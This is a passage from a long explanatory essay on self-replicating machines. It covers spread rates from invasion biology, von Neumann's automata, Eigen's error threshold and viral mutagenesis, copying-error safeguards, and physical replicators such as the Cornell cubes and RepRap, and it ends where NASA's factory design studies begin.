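Growth raises the exponent and distance lowers it. The edge of the population lies about where the two cancel, at x² = 4rDt², so it moves outward at a constant speed

v = 2√(rD)

Richer land holds more replicators behind the front but doesn't make the front move faster, because the front's speed doesn't depend on the carrying capacity K. The speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so a population that grows four times as fast spreads only twice as fast.

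Skellam tested the idea on muskrats, American rodents that had spread across central Europe after a landowner released five near Prague in 1905. If the front moves at a constant speed, the square root of the occupied area should rise in a straight line against time, and on Skellam's graph it did. By 1927 the muskrats occupied roughly 200,000 km², the area of a circle with a radius of about 250 km, so the edge had advanced by a little over 11 km a year.

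A straight line shows that the speed was constant, but testing whether the formula predicts the right speed requires separate estimates of r and D. Andow, Kareiva, Levin and Okubo collected these in *Spread of invading organisms* (1990) and predicted that muskrats would advance 6 to 32 km a year. Observed speeds ranged from 1 to 25 km a year, depending on the region. The two ranges overlap, but they are so wide that this is a weak test of the formula.

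If machines double in number every year, so that r is 0.693, and builders place new factories near old ones so that D is 100 km² a year, the front moves at 2√69.3, or about 17 km a year. If the doubling time fell to a month, the front would still move only 58 km a year.

While there is room behind the front, the total number of machines can keep doubling every year. Once the interior is full, growth is surface-limited, as the NASA team expected for factories packed on a plane, and the total rises only with the square of time. Since 1.41 squared is about 2, the occupied area doubles when the total time has risen by 41 per cent. After 20 years of edge growth the next doubling therefore takes about eight more years, and each doubling takes longer than the one before:

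| Years of edge growth | Radius | Occupied area | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 km | 22,000 km² | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 167 km | 87,000 km² | 4.1 years |
| 20 | 333 km | 348,000 km² | 8.3 years |
| 40 | 666 km | 1.4 million km² | 16.6 years |

After 20 years the system would fill an area about the size of Germany. At the same front speed, it would take about 400 years from its start to fill an area equal to all the land on Earth. If it could go back to doubling every year after year 20, it would take less than nine more years.

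### Jumps and shipping

Many invaders escape this slowdown by occasionally moving long distances. The Fisher–Skellam equation assumes that moves much longer than average almost never happen, but wind, birds and vehicles carry real organisms far. Andow and colleagues calculated that the cereal leaf beetle, a crop pest in North America, should spread by less than 2 km a year, but it spread by 27 to 90 km a year. Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche showed in 1996 that the front keeps accelerating when long moves are common enough.

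A jump helps because the new colony has empty space all around it. A hundred separate colonies have ten times as much edge as a single colony with the same total area, so at first their total area grows ten times as fast. They lose this advantage as they grow and merge, unless they keep sending out new colonies.

Zebra mussels, which came to North America from Europe in ballast water, spread in this way. Biologists first found them in Lake St Clair, near Detroit, in 1988. By 1990 they were in all five Great Lakes, and barges soon carried them down the Mississippi. The quagga mussel, a close relative, turned up in Lake Mead, in the Nevada desert, in 2007, probably carried there on a boat trailer. But jumping to new places doesn't remove local limits. Within about two years of the first sighting in the Hudson River, zebra mussels had eaten most of the microscopic algae they feed on.

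The Atlantic *Sargassum* belt may have started with a jump, though researchers disagree about where the seaweed came from. Jung and colleagues cite the hypothesis that unusually strong winds in 2010 pushed it out of the Sargasso Sea into the tropics. *Tracing the origin of tropical North Atlantic Sargassum blooms to West Africa* simulated drifting rafts and traced the first large bloom to West African coastal waters instead, which would fit reports of seaweed on beaches in Ghana in 2009.

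Ships, trains and lorries can carry machines from the crowded interior to any empty site, so their spread doesn't depend on chance events such as storms. Growth stays exponential as long as there are enough sites and enough transport.

How much transport this takes depends on what the builder sends. Suppose the stock of machines doubles every year and every new machine has to leave a full region. In any year the system must then ship machines at a rate equal to 69 per cent of its current mass. A cheaper method is to send a small seed factory to each site and let it multiply there. If a site takes T years to fill, the share of total mass that has to travel each year is

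1/(T + 1/r)

With a 100-tonne seed and room for about 100,000 tonnes at each site, T is ten years and the share is 8.7 per cent. The saving is only eightfold, although each seed grows a thousandfold, because a system that keeps doubling founds more sites each year than the last, and most of its sites are therefore young and still small.

World seaborne trade is about 12 billion tonnes a year. If machines took up all of it, the first method could keep a stock of 17 billion tonnes doubling every year, and the second a stock of 137 billion tonnes, which allows three more years of growth. After that, the shipping fleet would also have to double every year.

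Building the ships might not be the difficult part. A bulk carrier that weighs 12,000 tonnes empty, carries 75,000 tonnes and makes eight trips a year moves fifty times its empty weight annually. Even under the first method, ships would make up less than 2 per cent of the system's mass. Ports, roads and railways would add to the mass needed for transport. So would supplying feedstock to new sites without ore, because they would need deliveries for as long as they kept building.

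Travel time matters more as doubling gets faster. While a seed factory spends two months at sea, a system at home that doubles yearly grows by about 12 per cent. One that doubled weekly, like water hyacinth in a warm tank, would grow nearly 400-fold if it had room. Its builder would therefore have to send seed factories long before the home site was full.

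## The theory of self-copying machines and copying errors

The growth formulas so far assume that every copy works as well as the machine that made it, but it was once far from obvious that a machine could make even one such copy. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves. A machine that builds another, however, seems to need a full description of it and the equipment to carry out that description, so the product should be simpler than its maker. Freitas and Gilbreath give the popular version of this argument, that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars can make an assembly line. Von Neumann set out to solve this puzzle in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*.

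Sceptics also raised a logical objection. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself. If that description is part of the machine, the description seems to need a description of its own, and so on without end.

### A machine in a lake of parts

Von Neumann's first model of a self-copying machine, from lectures in 1948 and 1949, is known as the kinematic model. In it, a machine floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of spare parts. Von Neumann thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough. Freitas and Merkle describe a version with eight: four that handle signals, plus girders, muscles, cutters and welders.

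The machine consists of a builder, a copier, a controller and a tape. The builder can construct any machine whose description it receives, and the copier can duplicate any description. The tape describes the builder, copier and controller, but not itself. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that the tape is a zigzag of girders, in which an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint stands for a zero. Copying then takes four steps:

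1. The builder reads which part it needs, takes one from the lake and tests it. A muscle contracts when it receives a signal, for example, and a girder does nothing. If the part is the wrong kind, the builder throws it back and tries another.
2. The builder welds the right part in place and repeats the process until it has finished a new builder, copier and controller. This new body has no instructions yet.
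3. The copier duplicates the tape and attaches the duplicate to the new body.
4. The controller releases the new machine and switches it on.

The machine avoids the infinite regress by using its tape in two ways. It follows the tape as a list of commands during construction, and copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself. A longer tape doesn't need a more complicated copier, so the instructions can be as long as the rest of the machine requires. Cells work in much the same way. Ribosomes translate the genetic instructions into proteins, while other molecules copy the DNA without translating it.

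The tape can also carry plans for a product, which von Neumann labelled F. The machine then makes F as well as copies of itself, which is why an owner would want a replicator. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann adds that a random change to the rest of the tape will usually stop the machine from reproducing, whereas a change to the plans for F alters only the product.

### The 29-state version

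Von Neumann could not have given a rigorous proof using the lake without specifying exactly how parts drift, collide and join. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam suggested replacing it with an endless grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states. At each tick of a clock, every cell changes according to the same rule, which depends only on its own state and those of its four neighbours.

One of the 29 states is blank. Twenty act as wiring that carries and combines signals, and the other eight are brief stages that a blank cell passes through as signals turn it into wiring. The machine is a pattern of wiring with an arm that reaches into blank space and builds a second pattern there, cell by cell.

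According to Freitas and Merkle, von Neumann began writing up this version in 1952 but never completed the design. Burks finished the manuscript after von Neumann's death. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, described the first full implementation in 1995, which uses a slightly larger set of 32 states. Its body takes up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315, and it needs 63 billion ticks to make a copy. It can copy itself only once, because it doesn't return to its starting condition afterwards. A line of such machines grows by one per cycle instead of doubling, so a machine's ability to copy itself does not guarantee exponential growth.

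### What the proof leaves out

The kinematic model supplies the machine with finished parts, including working switches and muscles. The machine never mines or refines anything, so most of the problem of closure disappears. Freitas and Merkle point out that the model also ignores force and energy. Von Neumann meant to deal with energy later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts.

Von Neumann proved that self-copying machines are logically possible, but his proof also leaves out time, so it can't give a doubling time. Suppose the machine has a million parts of eight equally common kinds and takes one part from the lake every second. It will need eight tries on average to find each part, so building the body will take about three months. The proof would be just as valid if each try took a year.

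### How accurate copying has to be

Von Neumann's machine also copies its tape perfectly. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out what happens when copying is imperfect. Suppose the instructions are L symbols long and the copier gets each symbol right with probability q. A whole copy is then perfect with probability q^L. Suppose also that the best version of the instructions multiplies σ times as fast as the faulty versions competing with it. Selection can preserve the best version only if

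σq^L > 1

Taking logarithms, and assuming that errors are rare, gives a maximum length of about

L = ln σ/(1 − q)

where 1 − q is the chance of an error per symbol. The error threshold is the error rate above which this condition fails. Beyond it, errors spoil the best version faster than selection can multiply it, and it disappears among its own faulty descendants.

If σ is 10 and the copier makes one error per million symbols, the maximum length is about 2.3 million symbols. At that length, the average copy contains 2.3 errors and one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. Making errors ten times rarer increases the maximum length tenfold, while raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles it.

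This limit was severe for early life. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics* (2026) puts the error rate without proofreading between one in 100 and one in 1,000, which allows instructions of only about 100 to 1,000 symbols. More accurate copying requires enzymes, but the instructions for enzymes are long, and long instructions require accurate copying. *Hypercycle* calls this circular problem Eigen's paradox. Machine builders can avoid it by giving the first machine an accurate copier.

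The formula treats every error as harmful. If a share λ of errors is harmless, the effective error rate falls to roughly (1 − q)(1 − λ), which follows from the more general formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*. If half of all errors are harmless, the limit in the example rises to 4.6 million symbols.

### Tests in RNA viruses

RNA viruses are the natural place to look for the threshold, because they make about one error per 1,000 to 100,000 symbols copied. The poliovirus genome has about 7,500 symbols, so many of its copies contain at least one error. In another RNA virus, which infects cattle, about 60 per cent of spontaneous mutations are harmful, according to *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*.

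*Arenaviruses and Lethal Mutagenesis* traces the first experiments on the subject to John Holland and colleagues, who found that both viruses tolerate very little extra mutation. Later experiments used ribavirin, a drug that causes copying errors. In 2001 Shane Crotty and colleagues used it to make poliovirus lose its infectivity, and described the experiment as a direct test of Eigen's idea. *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, on virology.ws, reports that poliovirus can become resistant to ribavirin through a single change that makes its copying enzyme more accurate. This suggests that the errors are what harm the virus.

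Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, disagree with that interpretation. They argue that a population survives crossing the error threshold, but its fastest-copying version is replaced by a slower one whose copies are less often faulty. Suppose the fastest version makes three copies, half of them faulty, while a slower version makes two, a tenth of them faulty. The fastest leaves 1.5 good copies on average and the slower one 1.8, so the slower one takes over. The population goes extinct when every version averages fewer than one good copy. A drug that wipes out a virus therefore demonstrates extinction rather than an error threshold, and Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold experimentally.

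Later work mostly supports them. *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations* reviews experiments on at least three viruses in which the amount of viral genetic material kept rising for a while as infectivity fell, which suggests that the viruses were producing many dead copies. In cell cultures, a two- to threefold rise in the mutation rate eliminated HIV, which is close to the threshold that *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* predicted. That paper doesn't treat the match as conclusive, because defective genomes might have used up resources inside the cells that the viable ones needed.

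Mutagenic drugs do not always work. *In-Host HEV Quasispecies Evolution Shows the Limits of Mutagenic Antiviral Treatments* describes a hepatitis E infection that became undetectable during a first course of ribavirin, returned after treatment stopped and then persisted through further courses.

One possible reason is that errors are spread unevenly. Wang, Zhang and Chang (2026) argue in *Rethinking viral evolution* that some genome copies collect many more errors than others. If copies average three errors each and the errors fall independently, about 5 per cent of copies have none. Under one strongly uneven distribution with the same average, 25 per cent have none, and the virus is much harder to kill. The experiments show that too many errors can destroy a replicator, but not that the limit lies where Eigen's simple formula predicts.

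### Altered instructions

When a machine copies itself, the instructions can change, the new machine can fail to work, or the tools can become less precise with each generation. Changed instructions are the easiest to prevent.

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a whole file. A new machine can recalculate it from the file it received and request another copy if the result doesn't match the original checksum. With a 64-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in 18 billion billion of passing. If a trillion machines all received a damaged file at the first attempt, the chance that even one would accept it would be about one in 18 million. Since only undetected errors count in Eigen's formula, the threshold doesn't limit the length of a machine's instructions in practice.

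Computers also make errors while they run. When a critic raised this, von Neumann gave the example of a machine that makes one error in 10 billion operations, and so about 100 errors in a trillion. If three such machines compare results after every operation and accept the majority answer, the chance of failure over the trillion operations falls to one in 33 million.

That calculation requires the three machines to fail independently. If they share a design fault, they may all make the same mistake, and it will pass the vote. A checksum can't detect a mistake in the original file either. Such a mistake would reach every copy, so the most dangerous errors in a machine population are likely to be those already in the original.

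### Defective copies

A machine with perfect instructions may still come out broken. If each working machine starts b copies a year, a share f of them work, and a share d of existing machines fail each year, the growth rate is

r = bf − d

The table uses a system that would double every year if nothing went wrong (b = 0.693) but loses a tenth of its machines each year (d = 0.1).

| Share of copies that work | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
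|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 90% | 0.52 | 16 months |
| 70% | 0.39 | 22 months |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| 20% | 0.04 | 18 years |

Growth stops when the share of copies that work falls to 14 per cent. A factory can tolerate so many failures because it survives making a copy. A bacterium splits into its offspring, so at least half of them have to work. Sniegowski puts this limit at an average of 0.69 harmful mutations per genome. Above that, fewer than half the offspring are free of harmful mutations, and the bacteria are certain to die out.

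If a machine has 100,000 essential parts and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty, only 37 per cent of machines will have no faulty part, by the same calculation as q^L. But a factory can test parts before assembly and replace a bad pump afterwards, so a faulty part usually wastes some time and material rather than the whole machine.

The formula also assumes that defective machines do no harm. But a defective machine that keeps running and makes bad parts lowers the share of working machines among those built with its parts. Similarly, heavily mutated virus genomes can interfere with the copying of healthier ones, an effect that *West Nile virus unmasked* calls lethal defection. Builders should therefore design machines to stop when they fail a test, even if some of them could have kept working.

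### Why precision need not decay

A tool might be slightly less accurate than the tool that made it. If every generation adds an independent error of 0.01 mm, the typical total error after 25 generations is 0.05 mm. If all the errors go in the same direction, the total is 0.25 mm, which would ruin many bearings and gears. Machinists solved this problem long ago, since the first accurate machine tools had to be made with less accurate ones.

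A flat metal plate is the reference surface for much other work. To make one, a machinist coats a plate with dye, rubs it against another, and scrapes away the high spots where the dye comes off. Repeating this makes the two plates fit, but they may not be flat, because a slightly domed plate fits a slightly hollow one. In 1840 the English engineer Joseph Whitworth described a method that doesn't need a flat plate to start with, in which the machinist works three plates against each other in every pairing. If plate A is domed, then B and C must both be hollow to fit it, and two hollow plates can't fit each other. All three pairs can fit only when the dome is gone. The machinist also rotates the plates a quarter-turn between rubbings, because three plates with the same twist could otherwise fit.

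Machinists make accurate screws partly by averaging out errors. A lathe cuts a thread by moving its cutting tool along a master screw, so errors in the master pass to the new screw. A long nut that grips 100 threads of the master follows their average position. If the errors are independent from thread to thread, the average has a tenth of the error of a single thread. Averaging doesn't correct a master whose threads are all slightly too far apart. To correct that error, the machinist measures how far the tool actually travels and adds a cam that speeds it up or slows it down to compensate. The new screw can then serve as a better master.

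The measurement needs a standard of length, and modern workshops can use the wavelength of laser light. Atoms fix that wavelength, so the hundredth generation of machines can use the same standard as the first. A machine's precision then no longer depends only on the precision of the machines that built it.

Scraping and measuring add to the time each copy takes, and a seed factory needs measuring equipment as well as machine tools. It might have to import stabilised lasers. These methods also correct only errors of shape, so they don't remove impurities from the metal.

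### Could defective variants evolve?

Evolution by natural selection needs machines that differ, pass their differences on to their copies, and make more or fewer copies because of those differences. A fault that made a machine copy itself faster would spread unless someone stopped it, even if the machines had no goals.

The most worrying variant is one that stops making its owner's product. Suppose a system uses half its output to make copies of itself and half to make a product, and doubles every year. A machine that lost the plans for the product, which von Neumann called F, could still reproduce. If it used all its output to make copies, it would double every six months. Starting as one machine in a million, such variants would be as numerous as all the others after about 20 years.

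Smaller advantages spread too slowly to matter during rapid growth. A variant that started as one in a million machines and had a 10 per cent higher growth rate would need about 200 years to match the number of original machines. The originals would have to double 200 times in that period, and no planet has enough material for that. Small advantages would become dangerous later, once the population had stopped growing and machines were only replacing one another for centuries.

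A builder can remove the conditions that self-copying machines need to evolve. Checksums can catch nearly all random changes to the instructions before they reach a new machine. The builder could also keep the instructions at one protected site and send them out as needed, so that machines have no copy of their own to pass on. Most changes that did get through would be fatal. Von Neumann's grid machine, for example, is so fragile that nearly any disturbance destroys it.

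Builders would lose little by reducing copying errors, because engineers can improve a machine system without relying on useful accidents. The lunar factory in Freitas and Gilbreath's study was to change only by remote design and control. Viruses, by contrast, do benefit from errors. *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice* found that a strain that copied itself more accurately did worse in infected animals. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster wrote in 1977 that evolution is fastest right at the error threshold, in a passage that Altenberg (2019) quotes in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the field, separates replicators designed to evolve from those designed for manufacturing, and von Neumann was interested in the ones designed to evolve.

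This reply is convincing for random errors in the instructions, but machines could inherit differences in other ways. A badly adjusted lathe can make badly adjusted lathes even if every instruction file is perfect. If sloppy work is quicker, these lathes may multiply faster than accurate ones. Measuring each new machine against an outside standard would catch this. A controller that learns while operating and passes on what it has learned would produce variation without any copying error, so the builder would have to inspect what it had learned or erase it before copying.

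Deliberate changes are harder to prevent, because someone who can rewrite the instructions can usually rewrite the checksum too. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, protects against outsiders but not against the owner. An owner who wanted faster growth might let distant sites redesign their own machines and keep whichever designs grew fastest. This would restore variation, inheritance and selection even though every checksum was still correct.

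## Machines that have copied parts of themselves

The first physical machines to copy themselves were wooden blocks in a tray. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made them in the 1950s, and Jones, Haufe and colleagues describe them in *RepRap* (2011). When someone shakes a tray that holds only loose blocks, the blocks bump into each other without joining. If the tray already contains a hooked pair, the pair tilts the blocks it hits so that they hook together too. Two blocks can hook together in two ways, and each pair produces only pairs hooked the same way.

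The person shaking the tray supplies the energy, and someone has already cut the blocks to shape. Later machines have all relied on outside help too. In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called this help the *Rahmen*, or frame, which includes any energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts that a machine receives from outside. A machine that needs a simpler frame is more independent. According to *More Recent Developments*, a history of the subject, Zuse started building an automatic assembly machine as a step towards self-copying but gave up in 1974, apparently before it worked.

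### Robots that assemble ready-made modules

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University started with a remote-controlled robot that assembled a second robot, using fixed guides to line up the pieces. Another prototype couldn't copy itself directly, so it built intermediate machines of a different design, according to *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017). In 2003 the group reported a robot that worked mostly without a human controller. It took 135 seconds to join finished subsystems into a copy at three assembly stations.

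Matthew Moses tried simpler parts in a 2002 master's thesis at the University of New Mexico. His machine was a three-axis arm made from 16 types of snap-together part. Given enough parts, it could build a copy of itself, but its frame bent too easily and it needed outside help to finish.

The best-known robot of this kind is the Cornell University stack of cubes described in Zykov, Mytilinaios, Adams and Lipson's *Self-reproducing machines* (2005). Each cube is about the size of a fist and contains a motor, electromagnets and a small processor, according to Science News Explores' *Machine Copy*. A diagonal cut divides the cube into halves that swivel, so a stack of four can bend like an arm. The stack picks up new cubes and piles them into a second stack, which helps to finish itself. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that making a copy took two and a half minutes. People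 placed the new cubes at feeding points, and plates in the floor supplied power. The Engineer reports that each cube came with the complete program for replication, so unlike von Neumann's machine, the robot didn't have to copy its own instructions.

If every stack kept copying itself every two and a half minutes, there would be a million stacks after 50 minutes, containing four million cubes. But the cubes come from a workshop, so the stacks can multiply only as fast as the workshop makes cubes. If a technician needed eight hours to make each cube, the robot's two and a half minutes of assembly would be about 0.1 per cent of the time needed for each copy.

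*Evolution of Things* (2011) distinguishes between assembling basic elements and reproducing the elements themselves, and calls the second problem unsolved "even in principle". Bacteria make their own basic elements, so it is possible in principle, but no robot has done it.

More recent robots still start from finished modules. In 2022 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described robots that consist of small lattice blocks, called voxels, and crawl like inchworms over structures built from the same kind of block. They can add voxels to a structure and could in principle assemble another robot. Neil Gershenfeld, who leads the group, said at the time that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away.

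In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University reported robots that grow and improve by absorbing parts, but do not copy themselves. The parts are motorised bars that can lengthen, shorten and join at their magnetic ends to form triangles and pyramids. One pyramid picked up an extra bar, used it as a walking stick and moved downhill about two-thirds faster.

Lipson's laboratory produced copies of robots in 2026, using folding modules that each have two motors, a battery, a controller and magnets (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Budding*). A parent robot of three or five modules walks up to spare modules one at a time, and each attaches by its magnets. The new modules then fold into the parent's shape, and the two robots pull apart.

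A person steers the parent with three commands (forward, left and right) and judges by eye whether each module has attached. The process worked once with each size of robot, and nobody has tested whether an offspring can produce another. The robots are less autonomous than the Cornell cubes, but they collect modules scattered across an open floor, whereas the cubes had to be at fixed feeding points.

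In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues showed that clusters of frog cells swimming in a dish of loose frog cells push some of the loose cells into piles. In about five days, large enough piles develop into new clusters that swim and can do the same. Round clusters soon died out, but a C-shaped design that the researchers found by computer search lasted up to four generations. The researchers supplied fresh loose cells for each generation. The clusters made no new cells, so they were assembling copies from complex parts.

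### A printer that makes some of its own parts

RepRap, a project that the British engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2004, developed a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts from plastic filament. People do the assembly. Bowyer compared this to the relationship between clover and bees, because people help the printer reproduce and it makes them useful goods in return. Nearly all organisms depend on other species, so he saw little reason for a machine on Earth to be self-sufficient.

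Bowyer's team chose printing because it needs very little force. A milling machine, by contrast, needs a massive base that it would have difficulty making for itself. The team also rejected printing methods that use lasers or inkjet heads, because the machine probably could not make those parts.

Darwin, the first production model of the RepRap 3D printer, has a frame of threaded steel rods. It prints the corner brackets that hold the rods together, the housing for the head that melts the plastic, and various mounts and tensioners. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) lists what builders had to buy and why. Darwin can't print motors because they need magnets and wire. It can't make the nozzle and its heater from the plastic they melt, and it can't make smooth steel bars accurately enough. It came close to printing its own toothed pulleys, but its resolution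 was slightly too coarse. Builders also had to buy the circuit boards, cable, drive belts, nuts and bolts.

Darwin took about 100 hours to print a set of parts. Vik Olliver, a member of the team in New Zealand, then spent about 20 hours assembling them, and the whole machine cost about £300. In May 2008 the new printer made its first part, a belt tensioner, in 20 minutes. The new printer worked as well as its parent because builders can correct small errors with adjusting screws, although this requires measuring tools that they have to buy.

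Jones and colleagues give a typical printing speed of 19 millilitres of finished object an hour. At that speed, Darwin's 1,200 millilitres of printed parts would take 63 hours, so the printer must have run more slowly or stopped for much of the 100 hours. The 1,110 millilitres of printed parts in its successor, Mendel, would take 58 hours. RepRap's *Doubling time* suggests 36 hours for a Mendel set but puts a question mark after the figure.

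### How much of itself does it make?

Darwin is usually said to print 48 per cent of its own parts, counted by number and excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners make up 73 per cent of its parts, and including them reduces the printed share to 13 per cent.

Jones and colleagues also give weights and material costs, which allow other comparisons. The mass and cost estimates below assume that the plastic weighs 1.25 grams per millilitre and costs €25 a kilogram, and that the printed parts contain the usual amount of air.

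| Counting rule | Darwin | Mendel |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% | 48% |
| Number of parts, with fasteners | 13% | Not given |
| Mass | About 8% | About 16% |
| Cost of materials | About 6% | About 8% |

Mendel's share by mass is almost twice Darwin's, mainly because it weighs half as much. Its share by number is the same as Darwin's, but rose to 57 per cent when some users replaced its rolling bearings with plain ones.

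Sells prefers to count parts because each one is a distinct element of the design. Leaving out the fasteners is also reasonable, since glue could replace most of them. But Sells counts a whole circuit board as one part, however many chips and resistors it carries. Suppose a machine has 100 parts other than fasteners and prints 48 of them. If its boards and motors contain another 200 components, counting those separately lowers the printed share from 48 to 16 per cent.

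Other accounts often omit the rule used for counting parts. *Life-cycle economic analysis of distributed manufacturing with open-source 3-D printers* says in its abstract that RepRaps make about half their own parts, while the RepRap website has used 70 per cent. The most useful measure for estimating growth is how much of each scarce part a copy needs from outside.

Sells expected that simpler construction could raise Darwin's share to 67 per cent within about a year. Adding print heads for resin, metal alloy and flexible plastic could then raise it to 94 per cent, though the heads might take two years to develop. The remaining 6 per cent would include the motors, cable, heating wire and electronic components. When Jones and colleagues wrote in 2010, the share was still 48 per cent and a head for printing several materials was unfinished.

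### How fast the printers multiplied

Darwin's figures imply that the number of printers could double about every four and a half days if each printer starts another set of parts as soon as it finishes one and someone always begins assembly at once. *Doubling time* assumes a slower cycle of one week, which would still produce a printer for everyone on Earth in 33 weeks. It then asks why not everyone who wants a printer already has one.

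Four RepRaps existed at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 4,500 machines had descended from them two and a half years later. That is ten doublings, or one every three months. *On the Viability of the Open Source Development Model*, a thesis summarised on the P2P Foundation's website, put the doubling time of the RepRap community at six months.

Self-copying accounted for little of the early growth. In January 2009, Sells estimated that over 1,000 Darwins existed, largely because a company was selling kits, and wrote that growth through replication had "yet to happen". The population had therefore doubled about eight times in a year while hardly any printers were copying themselves. Over the next year and a half, when more owners could print parts for each other, it doubled only about twice. Both population estimates are rough, and the later one includes printers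 that can't make their own parts.

Even if everyone had wanted a printer, the number of printers could not have doubled every week for long, because each one took 20 hours to assemble. Adding a million printers in a week would take 20 million hours of work, or half a million people working full time. It would also take a million sets of motors and electronics. Faster printing would not have reduced the need for assembly workers or these components.

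The project's supporters had expected exponential growth to beat ordinary manufacturing. An essay on the RepRap website argued that RepRaps would beat their competitors because any 3D printer can make RepRaps, but RepRaps would not make competing printers. Sells compares a moulding machine that makes 10,000 combs an hour with a replicator that makes one comb and one copy of itself each day. After 18 days the replicators produce more combs per day than the moulding machine.

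The comparison holds only if the replicators need nothing scarce from outside. Today most desktop printers come from ordinary factories, which can mould a plastic part in well under an hour. Some companies still use printers to make parts for new ones. Prusa Research, a Czech manufacturer, has used hundreds of its own printers to make plastic parts, but people and other factories do the rest of the work.

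RepRap is weak evidence that more complete self-replicating systems can't be built. The project had a small budget, deliberately relied on people, and tried to fit as much manufacturing as possible into one cheap machine, whereas a factory can use many specialised machines.

### Simple parts make copying slower

| System | Parts supplied | Work done by the machine | Time per copy | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
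| Penrose blocks, 1950s | Shaped wooden blocks | Guides blocks into place while a person shakes the tray | Not reported | Repeats while loose blocks last |
| Moses's arm, 2002 | 16 types of snap-together part | Assembly, with help | Not reported | 1, with help |
| Johns Hopkins robot, 2003 | Finished subsystems | Most of the assembly | 135 seconds | 1 |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | Motorised cubes with processors | All the assembly, from fixed feeding points | 2.5 minutes | 1 |
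| RepRap Darwin, 2008 | Filament, motors, electronics, rods and fasteners | Prints 48% of parts, excluding fasteners; no assembly | 100 hours of printing and 20 of human work | 1 by May 2008; later ones uncounted |
| Frog-cell clusters, 2021 | Living cells | Gathers cells, which then develop by themselves | About 5 days | Up to 4 |
| MIT voxel robots, 2022 | Lattice blocks, some with motors or electronics | Places blocks | No complete autonomous copy | 0 |
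| Columbia truss robots, 2025 | Motorised magnetic bars | Absorbs bars and changes shape | No copy | 0 |
| Columbia folding robots, 2026 | Modules with motors, battery and controller | Collects and folds modules while a person steers | Not reported | 1 |

The two fastest robots had only a few complex parts to join. The Cornell cubes had to attach four modules, while Darwin had to lay down nearly five kilometres of plastic thread through a half-millimetre nozzle. Counting both printing and assembly, Darwin took nearly 3,000 times as long as the cubes, and it still needed motors and electronics from outside. Moses's machine used simpler parts, but its frame had more joints and was harder to keep stiff.

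The frog cells are an exception. They are far more complex than any of the robots' modules, but a new cluster takes about five days because its cells have to develop after they gather. The Penrose blocks are simple and join quickly, but the finished pair is hardly more complex than the blocks.

In 2008 Kiju Lee, Moses and Chirikjian proposed a score for how much a machine contributes to its own replication. The score is the number of parts divided by their average complexity, multiplied by the ratio of the simplest part's complexity to that of the most complex part. A robot made from four modules, each with a complexity of 25, scores 0.16. The same robot assembled from 100 parts, each with a complexity of 1, scores 100. Replacing one of those parts with a chip of complexity 50 reduces the score to about 1.3.

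Unlike a simple count, the score reflects how complex the parts are, but it doesn't account for speed, and it depends on how engineers choose to measure complexity. The demonstrations also don't show how quickly a factory could work from raw materials, because none of the machines started with ore.

### Robots in robot factories

Robots already help make robots commercially. The Japanese company Fanuc has used them to assemble industrial robots for decades. On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTech started production at a plant in Liuzhou with a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoid robots a year. UBTech says the plant fully achieves "robots building robots", according to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026).

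UBTech's own robots load, unload, stack and carry materials in the factory. Final assembly uses robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators, which help workers lift heavy components. Software schedules the work and tracks quality. Driverless vehicles and forklifts take finished robots to an automated warehouse.

The plant can complete a robot every ten minutes, a figure also given in the headline of TechRadar's report on the factory. This is the interval between finished robots, and each one takes much longer to make. Testing alone takes more than four hours, so at full speed at least 24 robots must be in testing at once. The robots it produces are not enough to double the factory, which would also need another building, more assembly equipment and more suppliers.

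Kanchwala describes four tasks: handling, assembly, testing and storage. Making a robot also involves winding motors, cutting and grinding gears, and producing chips, which all need specialised equipment. Much of that equipment already runs automatically, but robots would also have to build and maintain it before the whole system could copy itself. If handling and assembly made up a tenth of the labour of making a robot, fully automating them would still leave nine-tenths of the labour to people.

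## Design studies of self-replicating factories

Engineers use design studies to estimate how fast a whole factory could copy itself, starting from ore. They list the equipment, work out how much material and power each piece handles, and compare the factory's mass with its output. NASA ran the best-known study of this kind in the summer of 1980.

### How NASA came to study the idea

The idea for the Moon factory came from a NASA workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979, where, according to Freitas and Merkle, one group looked for ways to make very large space projects affordable. Its test case was making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon for satellites that would supply 500 gigawatts. Starting with 100 tonnes of machinery and about $1 billion, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years to do this, while one that copied itself first would need less than 20.

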